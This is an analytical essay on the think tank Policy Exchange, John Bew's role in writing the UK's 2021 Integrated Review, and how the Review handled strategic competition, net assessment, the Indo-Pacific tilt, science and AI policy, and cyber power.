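# Policy Exchange's Britain in the World project and the 2021 Integrated Review

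## The project, John Bew and the making of the Review

Britain in the World is the foreign policy and security research project of Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London. The historian John Bew led the project from 2016 to 2019. He then became foreign policy adviser to the prime minister and in that role led the Downing Street team behind the Integrated Review, the UK government's strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy. The government published the Review on 16 March 2021 under the title "Global Britain in a Competitive Age". One of its many aims was to make Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030.

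Policy Exchange has claimed a share of the credit for the Review, and Bew's move from the project to work on the Review makes the claim plausible. It is harder to tell whether the claim holds for the Review's technology aims as well as for its diplomacy.

### Policy Exchange and its foreign policy project

The Conservative politicians Nicholas Boles, Michael Gove and Francis Maude founded Policy Exchange in 2002. It is a registered charity and describes itself as independent and non-partisan in reports such as Howard, McKane and Woolley's *Defence and National Security* (2026). It does not publish a full list of its donors, so outsiders largely have to guess who paid for any given project.

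Britain in the World started in 2016, and that year's vote to leave the European Union gave the project its subject. Less than four weeks after the vote, Bew and Gabriel Elefteriu, the project's research fellow, published *Making Sense of British Foreign Policy After Brexit* (2016), which warned the incoming government against letting Brexit become another chapter in a story of British decline. They wanted Britain to reassure its main allies quickly, above all the United States, Germany and the EU's eastern members. They scorned a "neo-Elizabethan" foreign policy, by which they meant chasing bilateral deals with emerging markets. They accepted a turn towards Asia so long as it covered security as well as trade and did not alienate Washington.

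In the short term, they wanted Britain to signal that it would raise defence spending above the NATO target of 2% of GDP, appoint 20 more trade negotiators, bring the 2018 Commonwealth summit forward to autumn 2017 and seek a special summit with the next US president. They also wanted the government to tie defence spending to an industrial strategy that would help places such as Scotland and the North East. This proposal is the closest the published summary comes to discussing technology.

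The later papers, summarised on Policy Exchange's *John Bew* page, covered the same themes. One described NATO as weakening under pressure from Russian aggression and the EU's internal politics, just as the dangers grew. A second, published before a NATO summit in Brussels, argued that a world without the alliance would be more fractious and less secure. *In Defence of Collective Security*, an essay by Bew from the time of the Skripal poisoning in Salisbury, argued that Labour's leaders under Jeremy Corbyn were betraying the security system that Clement Attlee and Ernest Bevin had built. Bew and David Martin Jones, a visiting fellow, also wrote a set of starting principles for British strategy in Asia. They argued that Britain's prosperity would depend more and more on the region, and that Britain would therefore be drawn into its security problems. They wanted Britain to start by strengthening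 existing alliances and to accept that this would cause friction with China.

*The Cost of Doing Nothing*, on the consequences of failing to act against mass atrocities, was a project paper that Bew did not write. The Labour MP Jo Cox and the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat began it, and after Cox's murder in June 2016 Tugendhat finished it with another Labour MP, Alison McGovern. Tugendhat went on to chair the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee and wrote the foreword to a project report on Parliament's role in foreign policy, which came with a database of MPs' votes on national security since 2010. Bew then became a specialist adviser to that committee for its inquiry into "Global Britain", the government's slogan for its foreign policy after Brexit, so by 2018 he was already advising MPs on the question the Review would later try to answer.

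Very little of this work was about technology. Policy Exchange's page on Bew links to eight publications from these years, and none of the eight summaries mentions artificial intelligence, cyber or research funding. A reading list that Bew compiled with three colleagues comes closest. Policy Exchange introduced it by listing technological change among several kinds of change that were outrunning governments, and then recommended reading more history. Summaries leave things out, so this is weak evidence about any single paper, but it is better evidence about what the authors most wanted readers to take away. Two other works, *A Question of Power* (2018) and Bew's *Making Global Britain Work* (2019), matter more for the Review's ideas about rivalry between states.

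Bew left in the summer of 2019. In February 2020 the team from Open Europe, a think tank that had specialised in Britain's relations with the EU, took over the project. Everything Policy Exchange published on foreign policy after that, including its well-known November 2020 report on the Indo-Pacific, came out while Bew was in government.

### A historian of power

Bew grew up in Northern Ireland, the son of two history professors. His father, Paul Bew, advised the unionist leader David Trimble and contributed to the Good Friday Agreement. Bew studied and taught at Cambridge, joined King's College London in 2010 and held the Kissinger Chair at the US Library of Congress in 2013–14. At King's he set up the Centre for Grand Strategy, which tries to bring historical knowledge into policymaking. King's College London (2022) calls his method "applied history", in which he reconstructs the choices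 that past statesmen faced in order to think about present ones.

Three of his books show what he took from that. *Realpolitik* (2015) traces the word, which people now use for cold-blooded power politics, to an 1853 book by Ludwig von Rochau, a German liberal whose revolutions had failed in 1833 and 1848. Rochau still wanted constitutional government and equal rights, but he had concluded that liberals would never get them without first reckoning with foreign threats, the church and the other forces in their way. Bew called him "a liberal mugged by reality" in a 2024 interview with the historian Andrew Roberts for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

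Lord Castlereagh, foreign secretary from 1812 to 1822 and the subject of Bew's 2011 biography, is his example of how to do it well. Britain could not beat Napoleon on land alone, so Castlereagh held a coalition together and planned for the peace while the war continued. *Citizen Clem* (2016), Bew's Orwell Prize-winning life of Attlee, gives more space to foreign policy than other biographies do. Bew portrays Attlee as a patriot of the left who thought citizens owed duties to the nation in return for their rights, and whose government helped create NATO.

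Even so, Bew is not an obvious Conservative. In *The John Bew profile*, Church and Rodgers quote Jason Cowley, then editor of the left-leaning *New Statesman*, who remembered recruiting "an Attlee-style social democrat" strongly attached to the American alliance. David Lidington, who had been Theresa May's de facto deputy, doubted that Bew was a Conservative, but an unnamed colleague from the Johnson years called him "a proper Tory".

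It concerns alliances, order and the uses of power, and implies no particular view of science policy. Bew has since moved closer to that subject. In his lecture *Ernest Bevin*, Bew (2025) listed technological power among the kinds of raw power that states now exert without apology, and praised the Attlee government for fitting its foreign policy to its economic strategy. But he gave the lecture after five years in Downing Street, so he is at least as likely to have learned this there as to have brought it with him.

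The job offer came through King's. Munira Mirza, a colleague there who was about to run Boris Johnson's policy unit, stopped Bew in the corridor and asked whether he wanted to come into government. Mirza had worked at Policy Exchange earlier in her career. Johnson had no working majority, and Bew did not consider himself especially partisan. By his own account, he said no for two weeks before giving in. He started in July 2019 as a special adviser, a political appointee exempt from the civil service's impartiality rule.

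### How the government made the Review

The government announced the Review in the Queen's Speech of 19 December 2019, promising the most radical reassessment of Britain's place in the world since the Cold War. Johnson launched it on 26 February 2020. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *In Search of Strategy* (2020) records that he told MPs on 24 March that he was moving civil servants to the COVID-19 response and scaling the work back. On 9 April the official in charge, Alex Ellis, put outside consultation on hold. Work resumed in the early summer, with a new instruction to set a direction for recovery from the pandemic.

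By August the MPs on the committee were complaining that they could not tell who was in charge of the Review. They asked the government to explain the roles of the No 10 Policy Unit and the special advisers. PoliticsHome's *Number 10 urged to reveal who is driving major defence review* linked this question to Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser.

The government planned to run the Review alongside a multi-year spending review, so that ambitions and budgets would match. On 21 October 2020 it called that spending review off, which left the Review's own future uncertain. *What Can Be Salvaged from the UK's Integrated Review?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, suggested that ministers consider replacing the Review with a top-level paper on Britain's role in the world, to appear no earlier than the spring or summer of 2021. Defence still got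 a multi-year settlement on 19 November, when Johnson announced £16.5 billion over four years on top of what his party's manifesto had promised. Six days later the Treasury cut the aid budget from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income.

The RUSI analyst Jack Watling recounts in the institute's *A Post Mortem of a Disintegrated Review* that the Treasury attached a condition to the defence money. It wanted military purchases to favour production in Britain and to develop British intellectual property. Bew and Elefteriu had asked for something similar in 2016. That similarity is not enough to show that Policy Exchange influenced the Treasury, and it probably did not, since the Treasury had its own reason in the government's "levelling-up" programme for poorer regions.

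### Who wrote it

The government replied to the MPs in October 2020, five months before the Review was published, and the House of Commons Defence Committee printed the reply. Johnson led the Review through the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that deals with security. The foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, chaired a smaller supporting group of ministers. Ellis led a team of Cabinet Office officials that coordinated the departments and was responsible for "document drafting". A small No 10 taskforce of experts and officials worked alongside them and was meant to ensure that the Review reflected the government's priorities. It included one special adviser, Bew.

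The work had five strands: resilience, foreign policy, defence, the government's own systems, and "science, technology and data". Officials had collated more than 450 submissions from a public call for evidence.

On that account, officials in the Cabinet Office drafted the Review. Watling writes instead that a small team in 10 Downing Street drafted its core after consulting widely, and he thinks the coherence of the text shows this. David Quarrey replaced Ellis partway through, which Watling takes as a sign that the post had little influence on the important decisions. Possibly the Cabinet Office team assembled the departments' material and the No 10 group wrote the framing argument around it, though this explanation appears in neither account.

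Watling also reports that the army, navy and air force had largely finished their proposals by July 2020, before Downing Street had given them any substantive direction. In September they presented plans for a global presence. The No 10 team reminded them that Britain was making a tilt to the Indo-Pacific, meaning more diplomatic, trade and military attention to the region, and not a pivot. Russia remained the greatest threat. These priorities fit the views Bew expressed in the NATO papers rather well.

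Institutions with a connection to Bew tend to describe his part more grandly. Policy Exchange's *The Integrated Review* (2021), published six days after the Review itself, called him "the lead author" and traced several of the Review's ideas to his time at the think tank. The ANU National Security College in Australia, where he is a senior adviser, and the Hoover Institution, where he is a visiting fellow, both say he wrote the 2021 strategy and its successor. King's College London's *Professor John Bew* page says he led the No 10 team that produced the Review and also calls him the Review's "penholder".

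Bew told Roberts that he never quite says he was the pen holder, because ministers agree these documents and many departments feed into them. He joked that this also lets him disown the parts he dislikes. A minute or so later, he began a sentence with "as I was writing that document". Both remarks are probably true, since he led the central team and wrote a good deal of the text, but ministers and departments had the final say.

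Other academics also contributed to the Review. On the day it was published, King's College London's *Security Studies academics contribute to UK government's foreign policy and defence review* (2021) credited Alessio Patalano with arguing the case for the Indo-Pacific in evidence to the Cabinet Office, and Matt Uttley, Andrew Dorman and Benedict Wilkinson with analysis that began in a separate review of defence industry. The Cabinet Office also commissioned historical studies from the Centre for Grand Strategy, which Bew had founded. According to King's College London's *King's Centre for Grand Strategy reports informed UK government's Integrated Review* (2021), eleven of them examined how countries had changed strategic direction, from Britain after Suez to Malta's bid to become a "blockchain island", and six more dealt with carrying out a new strategy. Rana Mitter of Oxford and Kori Schake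 of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, were among the authors. Bew's ideas could therefore have reached the Review as easily through his university as through Policy Exchange, and anyone crediting Policy Exchange with a particular passage has to rule out the university.

The technology passages are even harder to attribute to Bew. Science, technology and data had their own strand in Whitehall, and none of these accounts puts Bew in charge of it. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told Church and Rodgers that the talk of Britain as a world leader and a superpower in many fields was "political presentation laid on top of the John Bew analysis". Ricketts was a critic of Johnson and did not work on the Review, so this is an informed judgement, not a first-hand account. Still, it suggests that "science and technology superpower" may be one of the phrases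 least likely to have come from Bew.

### After the Review

Bew stayed in Downing Street under Johnson, Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak and, for a few weeks after the 2024 election, the Labour prime minister Keir Starmer. During that time he moved from a political appointment to a civil service post. He led the No 10 team again for the Integrated Review Refresh, the 2023 update that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. King's credits him with a central role in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

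Bew left government in September 2024. He returned to Policy Exchange as a senior fellow for 2025 and gave his lecture on Bevin there that February. He was soon back in government, where he also led the work on the new National Security Strategy that Starmer's government published in June 2025.

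## Strategic competition and the shaping of international order

The UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), the published text of the Review, predicted that rivalry between states would intensify up to 2030 and that a country's power would increasingly depend on its ability to develop and use new technology. This forecast was the basis of the Review's case for investing in technology. Ministers also concluded from it that Britain should help to shape the international order instead of defending the old one, measure its strength against that of its rivals, and pay more attention to the Indo-Pacific. Policy Exchange has claimed some credit for all of these ideas, with better evidence for some than for others.

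### What the Review means by competition

The government used the term "systemic competition", which means much the same as strategic competition. Both describe long-term rivalry between states across military, economic and technological fields, short of open war. The government called the competition systemic partly because it expected democracies and authoritarian states to compete as political systems, with authoritarian governments trying to export their model. It also expected states to compete over international rules, especially in space and emerging technology, where few rules exist yet. States would compete in many fields at once, using cyber-attacks, disinformation, economic pressure and proxy forces to get their way without a war.

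The government saw Russia as the most acute direct threat and China as a "systemic competitor", but one with which Britain should keep trading and should cooperate on climate change. Ministers accepted that Britain would sometimes compete and cooperate with the same country at the same time. They expected middle-sized powers to gain influence, particularly when they acted together, and did not expect a return to Cold War blocs.

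### Threat-based and risk-based strategy

Policy Exchange saw the government's shift from a "risk-based" to a "threat-based" model of strategy as the most important thing about the Review. A risk-based planner lists the things that might go wrong, such as floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics, and prepares for each. A threat-based planner identifies a rival, works out its long-term aims, and designs a strategy with allies to deal with it. Policy Exchange objected that lists of risks oversimplify, encourage governments to wait for trouble, and treat dangers as separate when they may all belong to one rival's plan.

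Suppose Britain's mobile network depends on equipment from a company based in a rival state. A risk-based planner asks how likely the equipment is to fail or to let in a hacker, how much damage that would do, and which precautions would help. In Britain, a centre known as HCSEC did roughly this job. According to Chatham House, it advised the government on the risks of involving the Chinese firm Huawei in critical national infrastructure. A threat-based planner asks what the rival state could do with Britain's dependence over the next twenty years, whether it could use the network as leverage in a quarrel about something else, and whether Britain and its allies should pay to create another supplier. This planner might reject the equipment even if it passed every technical test.

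*Left in the Dark* (Clark 2019), a Policy Exchange paper by a serving army brigadier, suggested that control of technology should count as an element of national power, and gave possible Chinese ownership of the 5G network as the example. The government applied similar reasoning in the Review when it said that Britain might need its own capability where depending on "non-allied sources of supply" carried unacceptable risks. The government framed this as a question of risk, but the answer depends on who the supplier is, as it does in threat-based planning.

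Policy Exchange used these labels less consistently than its account suggests. Its *General McMaster knows where the West went wrong* (2017) contains the same attack on risk-based strategy, and the think tank reused one sentence of it almost word for word in 2021. But the 2017 article called the faulty model "risk" or "threat-based", as if the two were the same, and its remedy was to think competitively. By 2021, "threat-based" had become the name of the remedy. The argument barely changed, so this is probably loose wording rather than a change of mind, but it makes the terms a poor guide to who influenced whom.

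The Review also kept risk-based planning. Building resilience is one of its four objectives, on the grounds that nobody can predict or prevent every risk, "whether natural hazards such as extreme weather events or threats such as cyber-attacks". The government promised to get better at anticipating, preventing, preparing for and recovering from such events, and set up a Situation Centre in the Cabinet Office to help. The Review estimated likelihoods as a risk register does, calling another pandemic a "realistic possibility" and a successful terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "likely" by 2030. Its top international priority was climate change and biodiversity loss, where there is no rival to identify. Policy Exchange itself wrote, later in the same 2021 document, that the Review had put resilience "front and centre".

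Bew's position was more moderate than his former colleagues' and fits the Review better. In a December 2017 post for Policy Exchange, he asked the government to "adjust the balance" between managing risk and competing, and said that nothing in the new American thinking required an about-turn in British strategy.

### An American idea

That post was about the United States. According to Chatham House's *Trump’s new national security strategy* (2025), the 2017 US National Security Strategy made great power competition with Russia and China the central problem of American foreign policy. The Texas National Security Review credits H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, and his staff, especially Nadia Schadlow and Seth Center, with drafting it. The Integrated Review followed more than three years later. One could reasonably object to Policy Exchange's claim on the grounds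 that Britain took the idea from Washington, as it has taken many others, and that a London think tank had little to do with it.

Policy Exchange calls itself "an early pioneer" of the framework in Britain, at a time when McMaster and Schadlow were reviving it in the White House. The dates support this claim, which does not deny the framework's American origin. McMaster spoke at Policy Exchange on 25 January 2017, while he was still the US Army's chief thinker about future war, and said that the West needed to "think in competitive terms again". Within a month he was national security adviser, and the think tank was telling British readers, in an article that also ran in *The Telegraph*, to expect a change in American grand strategy, ten months before the new US strategy appeared. In a 2018 report, Elefteriu urged ministers to adopt "the logic of long-term strategic competition" and described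 China as a "systemic" challenge, a word the government also used later in the Review.

In December 2017 McMaster previewed the strategy at a Policy Exchange event in Washington. The prepared text of the speech, McMaster (2017), uses the word "competition" only once, about trade, and is mostly about "revisionist powers", rogue regimes, terrorism and sharing the cost of defence. Bew, interpreting the strategy for a British audience, nevertheless picked out competition as its most significant theme. He traced it to the Reagan years and argued that it predated Trump and had a deeper logic than Trump's wish to "start winning again".

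However, the government had its own direct contact with the White House. Mark Sedwill, Theresa May's national security adviser, shared the platform with McMaster that day and was running Britain's national security capability review at the time. McMaster called him "a great friend". Sedwill therefore did not need a think tank to learn what the Americans were planning. Policy Exchange gave the idea an early British platform and employed the person who interpreted it and later led the No 10 team, but it is hard to credit the think tank with more than that.

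One part of McMaster's argument is missing from the Review. In January 2017 he listed three fallacies in Western defence policy, the first being the belief that a technological edge would preserve military advantage. He said that adversaries were catching up and that a technology-heavy approach had led to smaller conventional forces. The Review's first objective is to sustain strategic advantage through science and technology. McMaster was attacking reliance on technology, not technology itself, so the two positions are compatible, but their emphasis is nearly opposite. The American framework can explain why the government expected a contest, but not why it thought science was the best way for Britain to win one.

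The United States has since moved away from the idea of strategic competition. Chatham House describes Trump's 2025 strategy as driven by commercial deals and accommodation with authoritarian governments. The idea has lasted longer in Britain, where Policy Exchange's *From the Telegraph to the Cloud* claims there is an "obvious cross-partisan consensus" that the country faces a long-range strategic competition.

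### From defending the order to shaping it

Bew's influence is easier to see in what the Review says about international order. The government wrote that Britain had spent a decade preserving the "rules-based international system" that followed the Cold War, and that defending the status quo was "no longer sufficient". It now wanted to shape the order that would emerge after the pandemic and extend it into cyberspace and space. It expected technology to develop faster than the existing rules, and wanted Britain to help write new ones. To do this, it planned to negotiate over technical standards and the rules for data, which it called "regulatory diplomacy", and to try harder to win elections for senior posts in international bodies.

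Bew had said much the same in December 2017, when he wrote that Britain had been present at the creation of the existing order but that being "the curator of the old structures" was "insufficient in itself". In *Making Global Britain Work*, his 2019 report for Policy Exchange, he turned this into advice for the next prime minister. The report's first recommendation, which Policy Exchange quoted in 2021, was a grand strategy of "creative conservative internationalism". By this Bew meant that Britain should keep the best parts of the old order, carry more of the burden alongside its allies, and help build a new system that suited its interests and values.

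Policy Exchange chose that passage to show its influence, so it is an unreliable guide to the 2019 report as a whole. The 2017 post does not have this problem, because Bew wrote it more than three years before the Review and for a different purpose. Its argument and wording are both close to the government's. Bew had changed his emphasis by 2017. His earlier paper on Asia with David Martin Jones made preserving the existing international order part of its first principle, according to the summary on Policy Exchange's website.

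Others were making similar arguments by the time the government started work on the Review. RUSI's *Taking Control*, written after the 2019 election, argued that foreign policy focused too much on protecting the international order and should start from the national interest. From a more liberal position, Hug, Baldoumas and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Britain's role in a changing world*, wanted Britain to help shape the systems it would have to work within for decades, as well as support the rules it had helped create. Bew's slogan also had a parallel in BrexitCentral's *In the age of Brexit, remember the role of the nation state*, which called for "a new conservative internationalism". The government could therefore have picked up the idea in several places. But Bew had published it by 2017 and was in the No 10 team that shaped the Review's argument, so it most likely came through him.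 This is the best supported of Policy Exchange's claims about the Review's general ideas.

### Net assessment

A government competing with other states needs some way to tell who is ahead. One method is net assessment, which compares a country's military power with that of its rivals over the long term. If a navy gained five ships in a decade while its main rival gained fifty, a net assessment would record a decline in its relative strength, even though the navy had grown.

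Net assessment involves more than counting weapons. Policy Exchange's *The MoD's newly independent 'net assessment' capability can make a huge difference* (2022) explains that Andrew Marshall, who developed the method at the Pentagon from the 1970s, looked for asymmetries, or differences between the two sides that one of them could exploit. Analysts have to study their own side's weaknesses as closely as the enemy's and ask whether allies would fight. Officials tend to resist this because it exposes their programmes to independent criticism and because the answers about allies would be embarrassing if they leaked.

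Elefteriu's *A Question of Power*, published on 28 November 2018, proposed an Office of Net Assessment in the Ministry of Defence, modelled on the American one. Elefteriu argued that great power competition had returned, that Britain had lost some of its capacity to make strategy, and that such an office would help restore it.

The defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced a Strategic Net Assessment capability in July 2018, four months before this report, so Policy Exchange was wrong to write in 2021 that the report "first put this issue on the UK public agenda". Clark, who was the prime minister's military assistant until September 2018, records the announcement in one of the think tank's own papers and adds that Elefteriu's paper analysed it.

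In Policy Exchange's defence, Williamson's July statement was thin. RUSI's *The UK’s Ministry of Defence Delivers a Bland Update* called it "rich in platitudes". On 18 December, three weeks after Elefteriu's report, Williamson made a firmer promise of "a permanent net assessment unit" (House of Commons, *Modernising Defence Programme*, 2018). The report, which Williamson had publicly endorsed, may have helped to make a vague commitment definite. In its 2022 article Policy Exchange claimed only to have "first laid out the full case", which is easier to defend, although the article still leaves out the July announcement.

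Policy Exchange could also have cited better evidence. In a February 2017 article on McMaster, it had already complained that the West had "mothballed" its ability to calculate military balances, and had named net assessment as the missing skill. Bew made the connection again that December. Both came before Williamson's announcement, though neither proposed a British office.

*A Question of Power* is also probably not the closest match for what the Review adopted. Elefteriu wanted an office in one ministry to study military balances, whereas Policy Exchange describes the Review as adopting net assessment as a tool for strategy across government. Clark had proposed something closer to this in 2019, a "National Power Net Assessment" that would cover diplomacy, economic strength and soft power as well as the armed forces, and would use AI and large datasets to improve the measurements.

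Clark thanks Bew, Elefteriu, a member of the No 10 Policy Unit and Rob Johnson, an Oxford academic, in the acknowledgements, which suggests how such ideas travelled. Johnson later became director of the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge and gave evidence in that role to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, had announced the office in December 2020, before the Review came out, and it opened in January 2022 with a planned staff of 15 and direct access to the minister. Officials and think tank authors in this small circle were reading each other's drafts, and it is often impossible to say who had an idea first.

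*Global Britain in a Competitive Age and Defence in a Competitive Age* (Cordesman, 2021), a critique by a veteran American defence analyst, notes that the Review and its companion defence paper both mention the need for serious analysis, but calls them "vacuums" when it comes to providing any. The office has survived, and it commissioned the longer study behind the Council on Geostrategy's *Why Britain's strategists need to wake up*, which argues that Britain still lacks a viable strategic culture.

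### The Indo-Pacific tilt

Policy Exchange's boldest claim is that "almost the entire" Indo-Pacific framework in the Review mirrored its November 2020 paper, *A Very British Tilt*. A commission chaired by former Canadian prime minister Stephen Harper produced the paper, and Shinzo Abe, who had recently stepped down as prime minister of Japan, wrote the foreword.

The commission's proposals and the Review do overlap. The commission wanted a larger and more persistent British military presence, closer work with India on climate and health, and more engagement with regional bodies such as ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. It advised Britain to support existing arrangements rather than pretend to lead. In the Review, the government likewise promised to respect the interests of others and work through existing structures. It aimed to have the "broadest, most integrated presence"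 of any European country in the region by 2030, and planned to send an aircraft carrier there in 2021. It also wanted to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. Policy Exchange says it was the first think tank to recommend this, in 2018. The commission's economic proposals also covered technology, including digital standards, intellectual property and supply chains less reliant on China.

According to Watling, however, the No 10 team was already reminding the armed forces in September 2020 that Britain was tilting to the Indo-Pacific, two months before Policy Exchange's commission reported. The report could therefore hardly have prompted the decision, though it could have provided details and reassurance. Bew's earlier paper with Martin Jones and Patalano's evidence to the Cabinet Office are more likely sources.

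Policy Exchange presented the tilt as a victory over Chatham House, the other large think tank in the debate. Niblett (2021), then Chatham House's director, had argued in *Global Britain, global broker* that Britain should broker solutions to shared problems rather than try to become "a miniature great power" again. He proposed six goals: protecting liberal democracy, promoting peace and security, tackling climate change, improving resilience in global health, championing tax transparency and fairer growth, and defending cyberspace. Britain would pursue them by linking democracies and, where possible, working with other countries as well.

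Policy Exchange said the government had "unambiguously" decided this debate in its favour. That is fair on the narrow question of whether to tilt, although the government also said that the bulk of Britain's security effort would stay in the Euro-Atlantic area. It is not fair on the wider question, because the government put climate change first among its international priorities, made global health part of its resilience objective, promised to defend democratic values and cyberspace, and described Britain as a "problem-solving and burden-sharing nation". Much of the Review therefore resembles Niblett's paper for Chatham House as well as Policy Exchange's work, but resemblance does not prove influence. Britain had already adopted its net zero target and hosted a global vaccine summit before Niblett's paper came out.

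## Science superpower, AI and cyber power in the Review

Johnson wrote in his foreword to the Review that Britain aimed to have "secured our status as a Science and Tech Superpower by 2030". The UK government came closest to defining this term in one sentence about the country it hoped to see by then, which would remain at least third in the world on the "relevant performance measures" of research and innovation and have a leading edge in critical areas such as artificial intelligence.

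Ministers did not say which measures were relevant, and whether Britain met the target depends heavily on that choice. By the figures they quoted, Britain was second for Nobel prizes and third for "unicorns", technology companies worth over $1 billion, but fourth in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of national economies. Britain was therefore already missing the target of remaining third on the only broad index they cited, but was almost certain to meet it on Nobel prizes, some of which were a century old. Ministers gave no measure for the leading edge in AI. Elsewhere in the Review, they used "superpowers" for the countries already ahead in technology, presumably the United States and China. Britain could meet the target by coming a distant third to those two, without being comparable to them.

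### Why science came first

The first of the Review's four objectives was to sustain strategic advantage through science and technology. One reason was that new technology raises productivity and creates skilled jobs. The government also saw countries as competing in science, with the leaders gaining military and political power as well as income. It expected the other three objectives to depend on this one, because Britain would need technology to keep a military edge, influence international rules and cope with the next pandemic.

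Ministers thought British research was strong but that the country was weak at turning it into products. Support for a new idea tended to run out before the product was ready, so companies and their intellectual property moved abroad before they had matured. Much of the plan therefore dealt with investors, visas, regulation and how government acquires technology.

The best-known commitment was to raise research and development spending across the whole economy to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. Companies do most of this spending, so the government could encourage the increase but not dictate it. It had more control over its own funding. It promised at least £800 million to ARIA, a new public funder of high-risk, high-reward research, and at least £6.6 billion for defence research over four years. It promised the intelligence agencies another £695 million for research over a similar period. The defence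 money had to cover space, directed energy weapons and high-speed missiles as well as AI, and the government did not specify how much would go to AI.

Three months later, Johnson's own advisers told him that 2.4% was too low. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Lord Browne, a former head of BP, made this case in a letter published as the UK government's *The UK as a science and technology superpower* (2021). They said the target would only bring Britain up to the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and would probably leave it in the bottom half by 2030. They wanted Britain to reach 2.4% within that parliament and then to have a clear plan for 3%.

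### Own, collaborate or access

Vallance and Browne also reminded Johnson that Britain could not lead in every field. They endorsed the Review's own-collaborate-access framework for choosing between fields.

A planner using the framework first asks whether a technology should be a priority, for which the government gave two tests. One is whether the technology offers the greatest social or economic benefit, or would help with the most pressing global problems. The other is whether Britain could take a leading position in it, or whether relying on "non-allied" suppliers would carry unacceptable risks. The wording doesn't make clear whether a technology must pass both.

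Britain would then choose whether to own a technology, collaborate on it or access it. Owning it meant leading all the way from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale, which required better funding, regulation and incentives at home. Collaborating meant offering a unique contribution that made others want to work with Britain, and required well-chosen partners. Accessing it meant acquiring it from elsewhere through deals, options and relationships, and might require public investment in technology companies. The government accepted that even a technology Britain owned would involve some collaboration and access.

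The framework is not useful for AI as a whole, because Britain is strong in some of the things AI depends on and weak in others. One could instead apply it separately to, for example, talent, models, chips and computing capacity, though the government did not divide the field this way in the Review.

The case for ownership is easiest to make for talent, because British universities train good AI researchers and the government was already funding fellowships to support them. But researchers can emigrate, and the government was also counting on its new Global Talent Visa to bring in others, so Britain would own only part of its supply of researchers.

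AI models are harder to classify under the Review's own, collaborate or access framework. In 2021 London had one of the world's best AI laboratories in DeepMind, but Google had bought it in 2014. Britain was home to the research but did not control how the results were used, which falls short of the Review's definition of owning. The government could pay to develop a British-owned model, collaborate by helping to test and improve other countries' models, or settle for access to American ones.

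For chips, Britain's sensible choice is probably to collaborate on design, where the Cambridge company Arm is a leader, and to seek access to manufacturing, since most factories making the most advanced chips are in Taiwan. The government was more ambitious and named microprocessors among the technologies vital to cyber power in which Britain should "take the lead".

Computing capacity means data centres full of those chips. Britain could own enough for public research and sensitive government work and rent the rest, but it would still have to buy the chips abroad. The choices also affect one another. For example, if a British-owned model runs on rented American computers, its security depends on the rental contract.

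The government came closer to this kind of analysis for quantum computing. It listed parts a quantum computer needs, such as specialist lasers and photon detectors, and said that British industry had significant capability in making them. But it did not say which route Britain should take in any of its three case studies, which covered quantum computing, engineering biology and AI.

### AI in the Review

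In a one-paragraph case study on AI, the government claimed an early lead for Britain, based on its research, start-ups and history in computing. It described an existing partnership between government, industry and universities, worth nearly £1 billion, which aimed to fund more research, support "effective and ethical adoption" and increase the supply of skilled people, partly through the Turing AI Fellowships. Defence and security agencies were investing more in AI for autonomy, cyber security, logistics and intelligence. The government was also reviewing what AI the country would need over the next decade.

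Elsewhere, the Review mostly presents AI as a useful tool or a field of competition. Ministers credited it with speeding up scientific discovery and listed it among the "battle-winning technologies" that defence research funding would support. They promised a defence AI strategy and a centre to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI. The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) fifteen months later.

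The government did not treat AI itself as a hazard anywhere in the Review. It mentioned the ethical framework that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had published for its own use of AI, and it wanted designers to build transparency and accountability into new technology from the start. It worried about surveillance, disinformation and job losses from automation, but did not connect any of these to AI by name. In the section on nuclear weapons, the government reserved the right to reconsider its promise not to use them against non-nuclear states if "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to chemical or biological weapons made this necessary. It did not name those technologies. The Review also did not discuss AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, or that help terrorists to build a weapon.

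The omission leaves a real gap in the Review, because ministers said in it that they would prepare for unlikely but catastrophic events. It is understandable, though, since the Review was published twenty months before ChatGPT.

Before the Review came out, Alexander Babuta's RUSI paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Integrated Review* advised the government to concentrate on ordinary uses of AI. Babuta argued that automating administration and data management would bring the quickest gains for defence and security, and that officials should test whether a product worked in the field before signing a long contract. Babuta also wanted a core team of data scientists inside government and enough training for senior officials to see through sales talk. The paper's claim that AI becomes less useful as problems become more abstract has dated badly, but its advice on buying has held up better.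 The government did not adopt the paper's main recommendation in the Review, which places logistics alongside autonomous systems without indicating which should come first.

### Responsible, democratic cyber power

The government's second goal under the science objective was to make Britain a "responsible, democratic cyber power". It defined cyber power as the ability to protect and promote national interests "in and through cyberspace". A country acts in cyberspace when it protects its networks, and through cyberspace when it uses a network to change something elsewhere, for example by disabling a terrorist's phone.

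Britain had been running a national cyber programme since 2011, focused mainly on security. The government now wanted a "whole-of-cyber" approach that also covered skills, industry, critical technologies, international rules and offensive operations. If a criminal gang kept locking hospitals out of their records and demanding a ransom, a government concerned only with security would help the hospitals patch their software and keep backups. Under the broader approach, it would also train more specialists, support companies that design more secure computers, impose sanctions on the gang's protectors and perhaps break into the gang's servers.

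Most of the funding for cyber power was short-term. The government set aside £305 million for its cyber security programme in 2021–22 only, and funded offensive cyber operations from the defence budget without giving a figure. The Review doesn't include AI in its examples of technologies vital to cyber power, although its AI case study includes cyber security among the uses of AI.

The National Cyber Force, which the government set up in 2020, carries out offensive cyber operations. It brought staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service (SIS, or MI6) and the defence science laboratory under one command for the first time. The government said the force might, for example, stop a terrorist from contacting associates, help prevent online fraud and child abuse, and protect military aircraft from targeting by weapons systems. Britain had also offered its offensive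 cyber capabilities to NATO for collective defence.

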